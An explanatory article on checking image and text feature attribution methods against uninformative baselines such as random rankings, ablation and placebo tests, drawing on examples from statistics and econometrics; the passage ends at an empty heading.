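# Random and ablation baselines for testing feature attribution methods

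## What feature attributions claim and why they are hard to check

A feature attribution method scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For image classifiers, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heat map over the image. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and some scientists hope to use them to find new associations in data. A map can look convincing and still carry no information about the model, so researchers test attribution methods against uninformative baselines, such as a random ranking of the pixels.

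In a well-known example, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two accurate image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. On a horse picture, the heat map for the first classifier, a neural network, was brightest on the horse and its rider. The heat map for the second, an older kind of model built on summary statistics called Fisher vectors, was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark naming their source. Cutting out this tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from car to horse.

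Editing the image is stronger evidence than the attribution map, because a map might highlight a tag only because it is small and sharp-edged. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found that popular methods highlight a watermark whether or not the model has learned to use it.

### What the methods compute

A feature is one coordinate of the model's input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the age of a patient. The input is x = (x₁, …, x_d), and the model is a function f that returns a single number. A classifier with many classes returns one score per class, so the user picks a class and f(x) is the score for that class. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature, each meant to measure how much that feature contributed to f(x). Attributions can be local or global (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, *Explainable AI needs formalization*). Local attributions,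 such as heat maps, depend on the particular input, while global attributions give each feature a single score for the whole model.

The simplest attribution is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight naturally measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The paper's map plots the size of each derivative, which shows where a small change to a pixel would move the score the most.

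Sensitivity of this kind can miss a contribution altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although x is the only input there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′ (a black image, for instance), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

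IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with x′ = 0, the feature now gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Applied to a model, the method starts with every feature hidden, reveals the features one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on this idea. Features can be hidden by averaging the model's output over all the values they take in the data, or only over the values that occur together with those of the features already revealed. These two choices give different scores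 unless the features are independent. If they are independent and the model is linear, the Shapley value is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the feature's weight times its difference from its mean.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, starts from the output f(x), which it treats as the total relevance, and works backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its activation, so the total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, acknowledges that many ways of dividing the relevance preserve the total and that some of them are useless. It gives an example in which every pixel's score has the same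 sign as the prediction, so no pixel could ever count as evidence against it.

### Ablation, and two meanings of "baseline"

Ablation means removing a feature, or replacing its value, to see what changes. It can serve as an attribution method and is also the usual way of checking other methods. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes an early version by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who slid a small grey square over a photograph and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian, the score depended heavily on the dog's face. Bau points out that the grey square is an arbitrary choice. A blur or a circle would have worked as well, and might have produced a different map.

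An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a removed pixel must be replaced with a reference value, such as black, grey, the dataset mean, a blurred value or a value from another image. The choice of reference value can determine the attribution. The formula for integrated gradients includes the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is zero for any pixel that equals its reference value. With a black reference image, the pure black pixels of a black cat therefore score zero, however much the network relies on them.

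Many papers, including that of Sundararajan and colleagues, call the reference value the "baseline". Experimenters also use "baseline" for a comparison condition, as in "does the method beat a random baseline?" From here on, "baseline" means only the uninformative comparison that a method must beat, and "reference value" means the value that replaces a removed feature.

### Why there is no answer key

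Anyone can check a classifier's predictions against the labels, but real datasets do not include the true contribution of each pixel, and people cannot reliably supply it. Someone asked to mark the pixels that should matter in the horse pictures would have outlined the horse, and would then have rejected the one map that correctly showed what the Fisher vector model relied on.

Sundararajan and colleagues reviewed the available empirical tests and concluded that none could distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model or artefacts of the altered data. If blacking out the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the classifier's score, the score may have dropped because those pixels mattered or because the network had never seen an image with blacked-out regions. They therefore argued instead from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should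 have.

Axioms do not produce a unique answer either. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. With both reference values at 0, integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path and so only changes in x₁ affect the output. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second feature is added, and each feature comes second in half of the orderings. Even though the function is fully known, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

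Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed, since every method builds in its own choices about references, paths or hidden features. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found large disagreement, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (identical rankings would score 1). They also cite a proof that no method can meet a short list of reasonable requirements at once. A tester who doesn't know the correct scores can still run a weaker check of whether a method's scores are any better than scores with no information in them.

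### Three senses in which a feature can matter

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "contributed". It can mean that the model's output depends on the feature, so changing only that feature changes the output. It can also mean that the feature carries information that helps predict the label, or that the feature causes the outcome, so changing it in the world would change the outcome.

Which sense a user needs depends on their purpose. Someone auditing a particular model wants to know what that model depends on. A biologist who trains a model to find the genes behind a trait is interested in the genes rather than the model, since many other models would have fitted the data equally well. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reports a simulation of the biologist's case, in which the label was the sum of the causal genes plus noise. Shapley values that respected the correlations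 between genes recovered more of the causal genes than Shapley values that ignored them. Choosing how to treat hidden features therefore partly means choosing whether to study the model or the data.

A feature can also predict an outcome without causing it. A symptom can be an excellent predictor of a disease, and editing the symptom in the patient's record will change the model's output, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues warn against reading attributions as advice about what to change in the world. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating causal importance, describes the reverse case, in which a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature. A model that has the second feature gains little from the first, so the first gets a low score even though manipulating it would have a large effect. *Null importance* (2026)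 argues that many apparent failures of attribution methods result from such mismatches between the question, the process that generated the data and the algorithm.

### A feature that helps without being informative

A small example, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, pulls the senses apart completely. Let the label s be +1 or −1, equally often. There are two features:

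x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where n is random noise from a standard normal distribution. One can think of x₁ as a microphone that picks up a signal plus the hum of the room, and of x₂ as a microphone that picks up the hum alone. The model subtracts one from the other, f = x₁ − x₂ = s + n − n = s, and predicts the label from the sign. It is always right.

Ablating x₂ by setting it to 0 changes the output to s + n. This has the wrong sign when the noise has the opposite sign to the label and a magnitude greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time, so accuracy falls to 84%. If x₁ is set to 0 instead, the output is −n, which is independent of the label, and accuracy is 50%.

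| Feature | Accuracy with the feature at 0 | Correlation with the label | Effect on the label of changing the feature in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (signal plus noise) | 50% | 0.71 | none |
| x₂ (noise only) | 84% | 0 | none |

The model depends on both features, but only x₁ is informative by itself, and neither causes the label (the label produces x₁). A feature like x₂, which carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature, is called a suppressor. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives a medical example in which earache is independent of cancer and has zero importance in a model with no other features, but gains importance once the model includes another variable, labelled Gum. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure varies with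 age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood pressure reading.

The main attribution methods all credit the suppressor, x₂. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Integrated gradients with a reference value of 0, the version of SHAP that treats features as independent, and layer-wise relevance propagation all give x₁ the score x₁ and x₂ the score −x₂. When s = +1 and n = −2, the inputs are x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2. The model correctly outputs +1, but the scores are −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. So x₁, which contains the signal, is scored as evidence against the correct answer, while x₂, which is pure noise, is scored as evidence for it. The suppressor's score is larger in absolute value than x₁'s on about 31% of inputs.

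Whether that is a mistake depends on what "matter" means. The scores are fine as statements about what the model depends on. Wilming and colleagues hold that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, because people assume this when they hear the word. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argued earlier for the same requirement. Some methods meet it in this example. Pattern, for instance, takes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But that 0 would mislead an engineer who wants to know what happens when the second microphone breaks.

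Turning down the hum in the room changes both microphone readings together, so their difference is still s and the output does not change. Ablation degrades the model's output only if it edits x₂ separately from x₁, which creates combinations of values that break the rule that generated the data.

### Spurious features

A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some arise from the way people collect data, such as the tag on the horse pictures, since nothing about horses produces source tags. Others exist in the world. Waterbirds appear mostly against water, so a classifier can score well by using the background, but it is then likely to misclassify a landbird in front of a lake. The survey counts the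 background as spurious because the intended task is to recognise the bird, and notes that the background would be relevant to someone who wanted to classify by habitat. To show that a feature is spurious, one therefore has to know what the model is for and where it will be used, in addition to inspecting the model and its training data.

A model that relies on a spurious feature would often do better in use without it, but a model that loses a suppressor does worse, at least while the suppressor's noise stays linked to the noise in the feature it corrects. A watermark can be either. If it appears mostly on pictures of dogs, it is a shortcut to the label. If it appears equally often on dogs and cats and covers part of the animal, a good model may use it to work out what lies underneath, as Clark and colleagues point out. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods do not separate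 the two cases, so a developer who trains models to ignore every highlighted watermark will fix those that use it as a shortcut but damage those that use it to correct for what it covers. Haufe and colleagues raise the same problem for a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and the outcome or removing sex-related variation from another feature, and the size of the weight does not show which.

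## Control groups and placebo tests in experiments and econometrics

Researchers in other fields have long had to test methods without knowing the right answers. A drug trial can't show how the same patients would have fared without the drug, so researchers compare them with a control group. Researchers who test attribution methods have borrowed two tools from these fields. A randomisation test measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good as the observed one. In a placebo test, researchers apply a method to a case where the right answer is zero and check whether it gives a nonzero answer.

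### The tea-tasting experiment

*Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), reprinted from a 1935 book by the statistician Ronald Fisher, describes a test of a lady's claim that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The lady knows that there are four of each and has to pick out the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight and only one is right, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4%, of getting a perfect score.

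Three right and one wrong can happen in 16 ways. To judge that result, Fisher adds the one way of getting all four right, which makes 17 chances in 70, or 24%. He includes the better result because a rare score is not impressive if luck would often produce a higher one.

The null hypothesis here is that the lady's choices are unrelated to what went into the cup first. Fisher requires a null hypothesis to be exact, so that it fixes the probability of every possible result. "She has some ability" could not serve as one, because it leaves the degree of ability unspecified. An experiment can disprove a null hypothesis but never prove it, since a lady who gets only two cups right may still have an ability too slight for eight cups to reveal. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call for similar discipline in work on neural networks. They argue that research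 on saliency maps (another name for attribution heat maps) relies too much on intuitions about individual examples, which researchers should turn into hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

The figure of 1 in 70 also depends on how the experimenter prepares the cups. Suppose all the milk-first cups had sugar and the others had none. A lady who could not taste the order would still sort the cups into the two correct groups, and by guessing which was which she would get a perfect score half the time. Nobody can make eight otherwise identical cups, because the china, the temperature and the strength of the tea will always vary a little. Fisher's solution is to choose at random which cups get the milk first. The differences remain, but they can favour the right answer only by chance, even if nobody has noticed them.

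Randomisation also deals with the lady's habits. Hemerik and Goeman (2019) point out in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* that she may prefer a pattern, such as the first four cups. Her chance of a perfect score by guessing is still 1 in 70, because the experimenter drew the true pattern at random.

### The p-value formula and the added 1

Fisher could list all 70 patterns. An image has far too many pixels for anyone to list every order of them, so a tester draws a number B of random orders and computes

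p = (1 + number of random results at least as good as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The formula rests on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are an example. A permutation test compares a statistic with its values on reshuffled data. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) takes exchangeability as the null hypothesis of such a test.

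Suppose a tester measures how well an attribution method's ranking of the pixels predicts the effect of ablating them, then does the same for B random rankings. If the method's ranking is no better than a random draw, the B + 1 results are exchangeable, so the method's result is equally likely to come in any place (leaving ties aside). If b of the random results are at least as good as the method's, the method comes in place b + 1, and the probability of coming in that place or higher by chance is p = (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 99 random rankings, of which two match or beat the method, p = 3/100.

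The added 1 is therefore the observed result, which under the null hypothesis is one more draw from the same pool. Many researchers leave it out and report b/B, which is a natural estimate of the probability. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With B = 20, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis this happens in 2 cases out of 21, so a test that should have a 5% error rate has a 9.5% error rate. Using b/B can also give a p-value of exactly zero. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get p = 0 even when no gene has any effect, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them.

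Testers must also avoid filtering the random draws. Some published studies kept only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of the treated cases into the control group and half of the controls into the treated group. Hemerik and Goeman warn that this tends to produce far too many false positives. Discarding random rankings because they look too much like the attribution method's ranking would carry a similar risk.

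### LaLonde's test of econometric methods

A small p-value shows that luck is a poor explanation of a result. Economists also wanted to know whether their estimates were right, and in 1986 Robert LaLonde used a randomised trial to check. Imbens and Xu (2025) retell his study and reanalyse the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The trial came from the National Supported Work programme in the United States, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and chose at random who received it. The estimated effect on 1978 earnings was about $886 for men and $851 for women.

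LaLonde then replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do, and tested whether the standard statistical adjustments of the time reproduced the trial's answer. Many did not. The estimates were often large and negative and varied widely with the details of the model, and checks of how well each model fitted the data did little to help choose between the models. The groups were very different to begin with. In 1975 the men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys.

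LaLonde also ran what is now called a placebo test. The training took place after 1975, so a sound method should estimate its effect on 1975 earnings as zero. The estimates were close to zero with the randomised control group, but many of those with the survey groups were large, negative and statistically significant, which suggested that the adjustments had failed to make the groups comparable.

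Four decades later, Imbens and Xu find that modern methods have solved part of the problem. Economists now begin by discarding people who have no counterpart in the other group. Once the groups overlap, most methods give similar answers. In the most widely used version of the data, which combines a subset of the trained men with one of the surveys, several methods come close to the trial's estimate of $1,794. But when Imbens and Xu make 1975 earnings the outcome, every method gives a large negative effect. They suspect that the good match with the trial gave researchers "a false sense of confidence". On the original sample of men, modern methods miss the trial's answer, as LaLonde's did.

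Matching the average was also easier than matching individuals. In the full version of the popular dataset, one method came close to the trial's average effect, but its estimates for individual men ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while those from the trial data ranged from −$236 to $3,817.

Imbens and Xu conclude that methods without randomisation can sometimes replace a randomised trial. This requires that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone received the training was unrelated to what they would have earned without it. Economists call this assumption unconfoundedness. Data cannot prove it, but a placebo test can make it more or less credible. Data from a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which include six years of earnings from before their wins, pass such tests easily.

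### From job training to heat maps

In a test of attributions, the attribution method corresponds to LaLonde's estimators, and an ablation or a planted feature corresponds to the randomised trial, the benchmark that the method should reproduce. An input that cannot matter, such as a column of data that the model never uses, corresponds to 1975 earnings.

Ablation is a weaker benchmark than a trial, since its result depends on the reference value. Planting a feature gives the experimenter more control, although they must still check that the model learned to use it. LaLonde's data also give reason for caution about two common arguments for attribution methods: that several methods agree, and that a method does well on average over a test set. In the placebo test, all the estimators agreed on a large negative effect that did not exist. A good average is compatible with bad individual heat maps,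 and people usually read the maps one image at a time.

The right placebo depends on what the attribution method is supposed to find. A suppressor, such as the microphone that picks up only the hum of the room, is a fair placebo for a method that should find informative features, but a bad one for a method that should find the features the model depends on. Even a column of random numbers is a safe placebo for the second kind of method only if the model has not overfit to it.

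Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2023), in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, add that a placebo analysis must resemble the original closely enough to reproduce a suspected flaw. They cite a study of Ukraine in which precincts with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties. These precincts might have favoured Russia anyway, so the researchers also looked at reception of Russian sports channels. It should show the same pattern if that explanation is right, but they found no link with the vote.

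Some placebos for attribution methods would fail this requirement. With a black reference image, integrated gradients gives all black pixels a score of zero, whether or not the network uses them. A zero for a black pixel that the network ignores is therefore not evidence that the method works.

### What each baseline tests

When an attribution method beats a baseline, the meaning of that result depends on which baseline was used. *Interpretability As A Science*, an undated blog post on hypothesis tests for neural networks, gives the example that apples may contain a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruits. Baselines for attribution methods differ in the same way, because each removes a different kind of information and keeps the rest.

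| Baseline | What it keeps fixed | What it destroys | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | The model, the inputs and the ablation procedure | Any link between a feature's rank and its effect | The method's ranking is no better than an order drawn by chance |
| Edge detector (a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness) | The image and its visible outlines | All information about the model | The map is no better than one that a filter can draw from the image alone |
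| Randomised network | The architecture, the inputs and the attribution method | Everything the weights learned in training | The attributions do not depend on what the network learned |
| Shuffled labels (a network trained after a random reordering of the labels) | The architecture, the inputs and the training procedure | The relation between inputs and labels | The attributions do not depend on the relation between inputs and labels |
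| Placebo feature | The model, the other features and the attribution method | The feature's power to affect the output | A real feature scores no higher than one that cannot matter |
| Placebo explanation (a display that looks like an explanation but is unrelated to the model's decision) | The users, their task and the look of the display | The link between the explanation and the decision | People do the task no better with the real explanation than with an empty one |

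A result can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard software found apparent responses in the brain because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper treats such errors as the easy case because a correction removes them. It is more concerned with findings on neural networks that are well above chance but no larger than what the same analysis finds in a randomised network. A tester who compared these findings only with chance would count them as discoveries.

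### What follows from failing and from passing

Suppose that a method's scores are supposed to carry information about what a model relies on. If the method fails to beat a baseline, the argument against it is:

1. If the scores carried this information, the method would do better than the baseline.
2. The test was sensitive enough to show the difference.
3. It showed no difference.
4. Therefore, the scores do not carry this information.

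Beating the baseline is necessary only if a correct attribution would beat it, which is not true for every model. If a model gives every pixel the same weight, no ranking can beat a random one, and if a model relies on outlines, a correct map will look much like the output of an edge detector. The tester therefore has to choose models and images for which a correct attribution would differ clearly from the baseline.

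The second premise is about statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference. Fisher's example is a tea test with three cups of each kind. Guessing would produce a perfect score 1 time in 20, so an experimenter who ignores results that are this likely by luck could not be convinced by anything the lady did. With six cups of each kind, she could misidentify one of each and still pass, because guessing does at least that well only 37 times in 924, or about 4% of the time.

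If the method beats the baseline, the argument in its favour is:

1. The method did better than the baseline, by more than luck would explain.
2. Only information about the model could have produced the difference.
3. Therefore, the scores carry information about the model.

The test supports only the first premise, and the second is often false. For example, photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture, so a map that always highlights the centre can beat a random ranking without any access to the model.

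Even when both premises hold, beating a baseline does not show that the scores are correct. A ranking with the most important pixel first and the rest in random order contains some information but is nearly useless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also stresses that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, so one of them beating a baseline does not rule out the others.

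The null hypothesis of a placebo test is that the method is sound, and the method fails if it finds an effect where there is none. Low statistical power therefore favours the method in a placebo test but counts against it in a comparison with a random ranking. Eggers and colleagues note that social scientists often present a passed placebo test as support for their design even when the test had little chance of exposing a flaw.

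They use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should count. Let p₀ be the probability that a sound method fails the test and p₁ the probability that an unsound one fails. Then

odds of "sound" after a pass = earlier odds × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)

odds of "sound" after a failure = earlier odds × p₀/p₁

If sound methods fail the test 5% of the time and unsound ones 60%, a failure divides the odds that a method is sound by 12, while a pass multiplies them by only 2.4. If unsound methods fail just 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.06 and is hardly worth reporting. If sound and unsound methods fail equally often, neither result is evidence about whether a method is sound.

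### Where the analogy with random assignment breaks down

The tea test works because the experimenter randomised the order of the cups. In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2022) reserve the term "randomization test" for experiments that were physically randomised. They call the same calculation on data that nobody randomised a quasi-randomisation test. Its p-value depends on the assumption that the shuffled items were exchangeable.

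Zhang and Zhao illustrate the difference with a trial in an Australian hospital, where six wards lost their weekend allied health services one after another, in random order, to test whether patients then stayed longer. Shuffling the order of the wards, which the trial had randomised, gave p = 0.083 for the simple difference in average stay. Six other tests shuffled the patients' months of admission or their wards, in various combinations, and all gave p-values of 0.003 or less. These smaller p-values rely on treating patients from different wards or months as interchangeable, but the wards had different specialties. When they adjusted for the ward, all seven tests gave p-values below 0.01, so in this case a better statistic removed most of the disagreement.

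Economists have the same difficulty when a law affects only one place. To study a 1988 tobacco tax in California, they compared each of 39 states with a weighted average of the others and measured how far the two later diverged. California diverged the most, which gives p = 1/39, or 0.026. This p-value would be valid if every state had been equally likely to get the tax. In *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, Lei and Sudijono (2025) use a refined test that gives p = 0.024, but they calculate that this could rise above 0.05 if the states' chances differed from an equal share by a factor of about 1.4.

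Most comparisons of attributions with random rankings are quasi-randomisation tests in Zhang and Zhao's sense. The tester randomises the rankings, but not which pixels the model relies on. A map that always highlights the centre of the image can therefore score much better than random, whereas the lady in Fisher's tea-tasting experiment gains nothing by always choosing the first four cups, because the cups are in random order. An edge detector or a fixed map of the centre is therefore a useful extra baseline, although it guards only against a bias that the tester has already thought of.

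Planted features can restore random assignment. An experimenter could prepare eight similar marks, randomly choose four to appear with the label in the training images, and then compute attributions for new images that contain all eight. A method that ignored the model would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four, whichever marks it tended to favour. Each experiment would need a new random draw and a newly trained model, because testing more images on the same model does not repeat the random assignment.

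## Comparing attributions with random rankings by removing features

The most common test of an attribution method removes features in order of their scores and records how the model's output changes. The model stays the same throughout. If the scores are informative, removing the highest-scoring features should lower the output faster than removing features in a random order.

### Removal curves and their scores

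A deletion test starts from the original image. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixel (or block of pixels) with a reference value, runs the model and records the score for the class it predicted for the original image. They then also replace the second-highest pixel, and continue down the ranking. A good ranking makes the class score fall early. An insertion test starts from an image consisting only of reference values and restores the original pixels, highest-scoring first, so a good ranking makes the class score rise early. Testers can also remove the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which case the class score should stay high for as long as possible.

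Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, condensed the deletion curve into a single number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k removals and L the total number of removals, then for one image

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The published score is the drop in output averaged along the curve and then over all test images, so higher is better. Other papers report the area under the curve, where lower is better, or divide by L instead of L + 1.

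Tests on text often score a set of words R instead of a full ranking. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the two usual measures, where f is the probability of the predicted class:

comprehensiveness = f(all words) − f(all words except R)

sufficiency = f(all words) − f(only the words in R)

High comprehensiveness means that removing R weakens the prediction. Low sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means that R alone nearly preserves the prediction. Testers usually take the highest-scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as R and average the results.

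### Why a score needs a random ranking beside it

Suppose a model's output is the sum of four features' contributions, 5, 3, 1 and 1, and removing a feature subtracts its contribution. Removing all four takes the output from 10 to 0 in any order, so the order affects only the values in between.

| Order of removal | Drop after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 1 (correct) | 0, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.4 |
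| Average of all orders | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5.0 |
| 1, 1, 3, 5 (reversed) | 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 3.6 |

A random ranking scores 5.0 on average, and the correct order scores only 1.4 points higher, at 6.4. In a second model, four features contribute 3.2 each. The drops are 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 and 12.8, and every possible order scores 6.4. A score of 6.4 is therefore the best possible result for the first model but no better than chance for the second.

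One input with four features is also too little to rule out luck. The two features that contribute 1 are interchangeable, so 2 of the 24 possible orders are correct and a random ranking scores 6.4 one time in 12. Real tests use far more features and average over many images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) drew 100 random pixel orders for every image and used their mean score and the score of an edge detector as baselines.

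A study of breast scans shows how a random ranking can change the interpretation of a result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a transformer network that sorts MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines a network's internal activations with gradients, scored 0.347 when they painted the removed patches black and a similar 0.336 when they made the network ignore the patches. The random ranking scored 0.355 in the first test and 0.512 in the second, so Grad-CAM did much better than chance only in the second. The other methods were also close to chance with black patches, at 0.346 to 0.358. The study used only 116 test scans and a network that was right 57% of the time, so its order of the methods may not carry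 over to other models.

A random ranking can also show that a method does worse than chance. Samek and colleagues tested three methods on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, replacing small blocks of each image with random values until about 16% of it was gone. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the same researchers had invented, beat the random ranking on all three collections. Gradient maps fell below the random ranking on one collection, SUN397, but for the same network they started out above it on another, MIT Places. The researchers attribute this to the network's training on MIT Places photographs, which they say made its gradients less reliable on pictures from elsewhere.

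A random ranking is not enough for comparing scores between models, because the best score any ranking could reach differs from model to model. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) tried every order of removal on short restaurant and shop reviews. The best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. On longer texts, where they had to approximate these two limits, rescaling often changed the order of the models but mostly preserved the order of the attribution methods within each model. They found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared raw scores across models.

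The rescaled score still does not show how random rankings score on average. In an additive model, their average is halfway between the worst and best scores, as 5.0 is between 3.6 and 6.4. In other models, it can be anywhere between them.

### Redundant features

Suppose that a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and that either word is enough to convince the model that the review is negative. Removing one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. A small model with the same structure is

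f = 8 × max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ + x₄

where all four features equal 1 and the reference value is 0. The output is 10. Removing x₁ alone or x₂ alone leaves it at 10, while removing x₃ or x₄ lowers it by 1. An attribution method that ablates one feature at a time therefore puts x₃ and x₄ first. In a deletion test its ranking scores 3.0, while random rankings average 3.7 and the best order, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, scores 5.4. The method measured every single removal correctly and still did worse than chance. Shapley values, which also count what happens when other features are already missing, give the features 4, 4, 1 and 1 and lead to the best order.

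The insertion test has a different best order, which is x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂. Restoring x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 8, after which x₂ adds nothing and so should come last. In the deletion test, this order scores 2.6, the lowest possible score.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict in the same way. Removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the model's output by 8 points, but removing x₁ and x₃ lowers it by only 1, so {x₁, x₂} is the more comprehensive set. Keeping only x₁ and x₂ leaves an output of 8, whereas keeping only x₁ and x₃ leaves 9, so {x₁, x₃} is the more sufficient set. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures and a third, which tests whether the scores predict the size of each change, can all rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They consider none of the three the correct one. A tester has to decide what the explanation is meant to show, for instance that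 the prediction depends on these words or that these words would have been enough, and choose the measure accordingly. A method that loses to a random ranking on one of these tests may produce explanations better suited to another.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the output may fall only because the model was not trained on inputs with features removed. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection about blacked-out pixels.

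Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a more careful version of the objection. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the drop in output. The problem is in interpreting that drop, because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to a strange input may reflect something else.

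Their example is a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The tester removes the input's only word by replacing it with a mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. The training data for the task never contained this symbol, so the model's output for it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights and the training settings. The tester still measures each word's importance as the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for the mask token.

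Hase and colleagues add copies of the training texts with most of the words randomly removed, so that the model becomes familiar with such inputs. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. It also changed the scores a great deal. On a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best word sets from a random search fell from 56 to 32 points. The original model's reactions to damaged text apparently inflated its score, although the two models may also rely on different words. Other researchers leave the original training unchanged and train a new model on the altered inputs, which tests what a model could learn from those inputs rather than what the original model uses.

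### What a random ranking controls for

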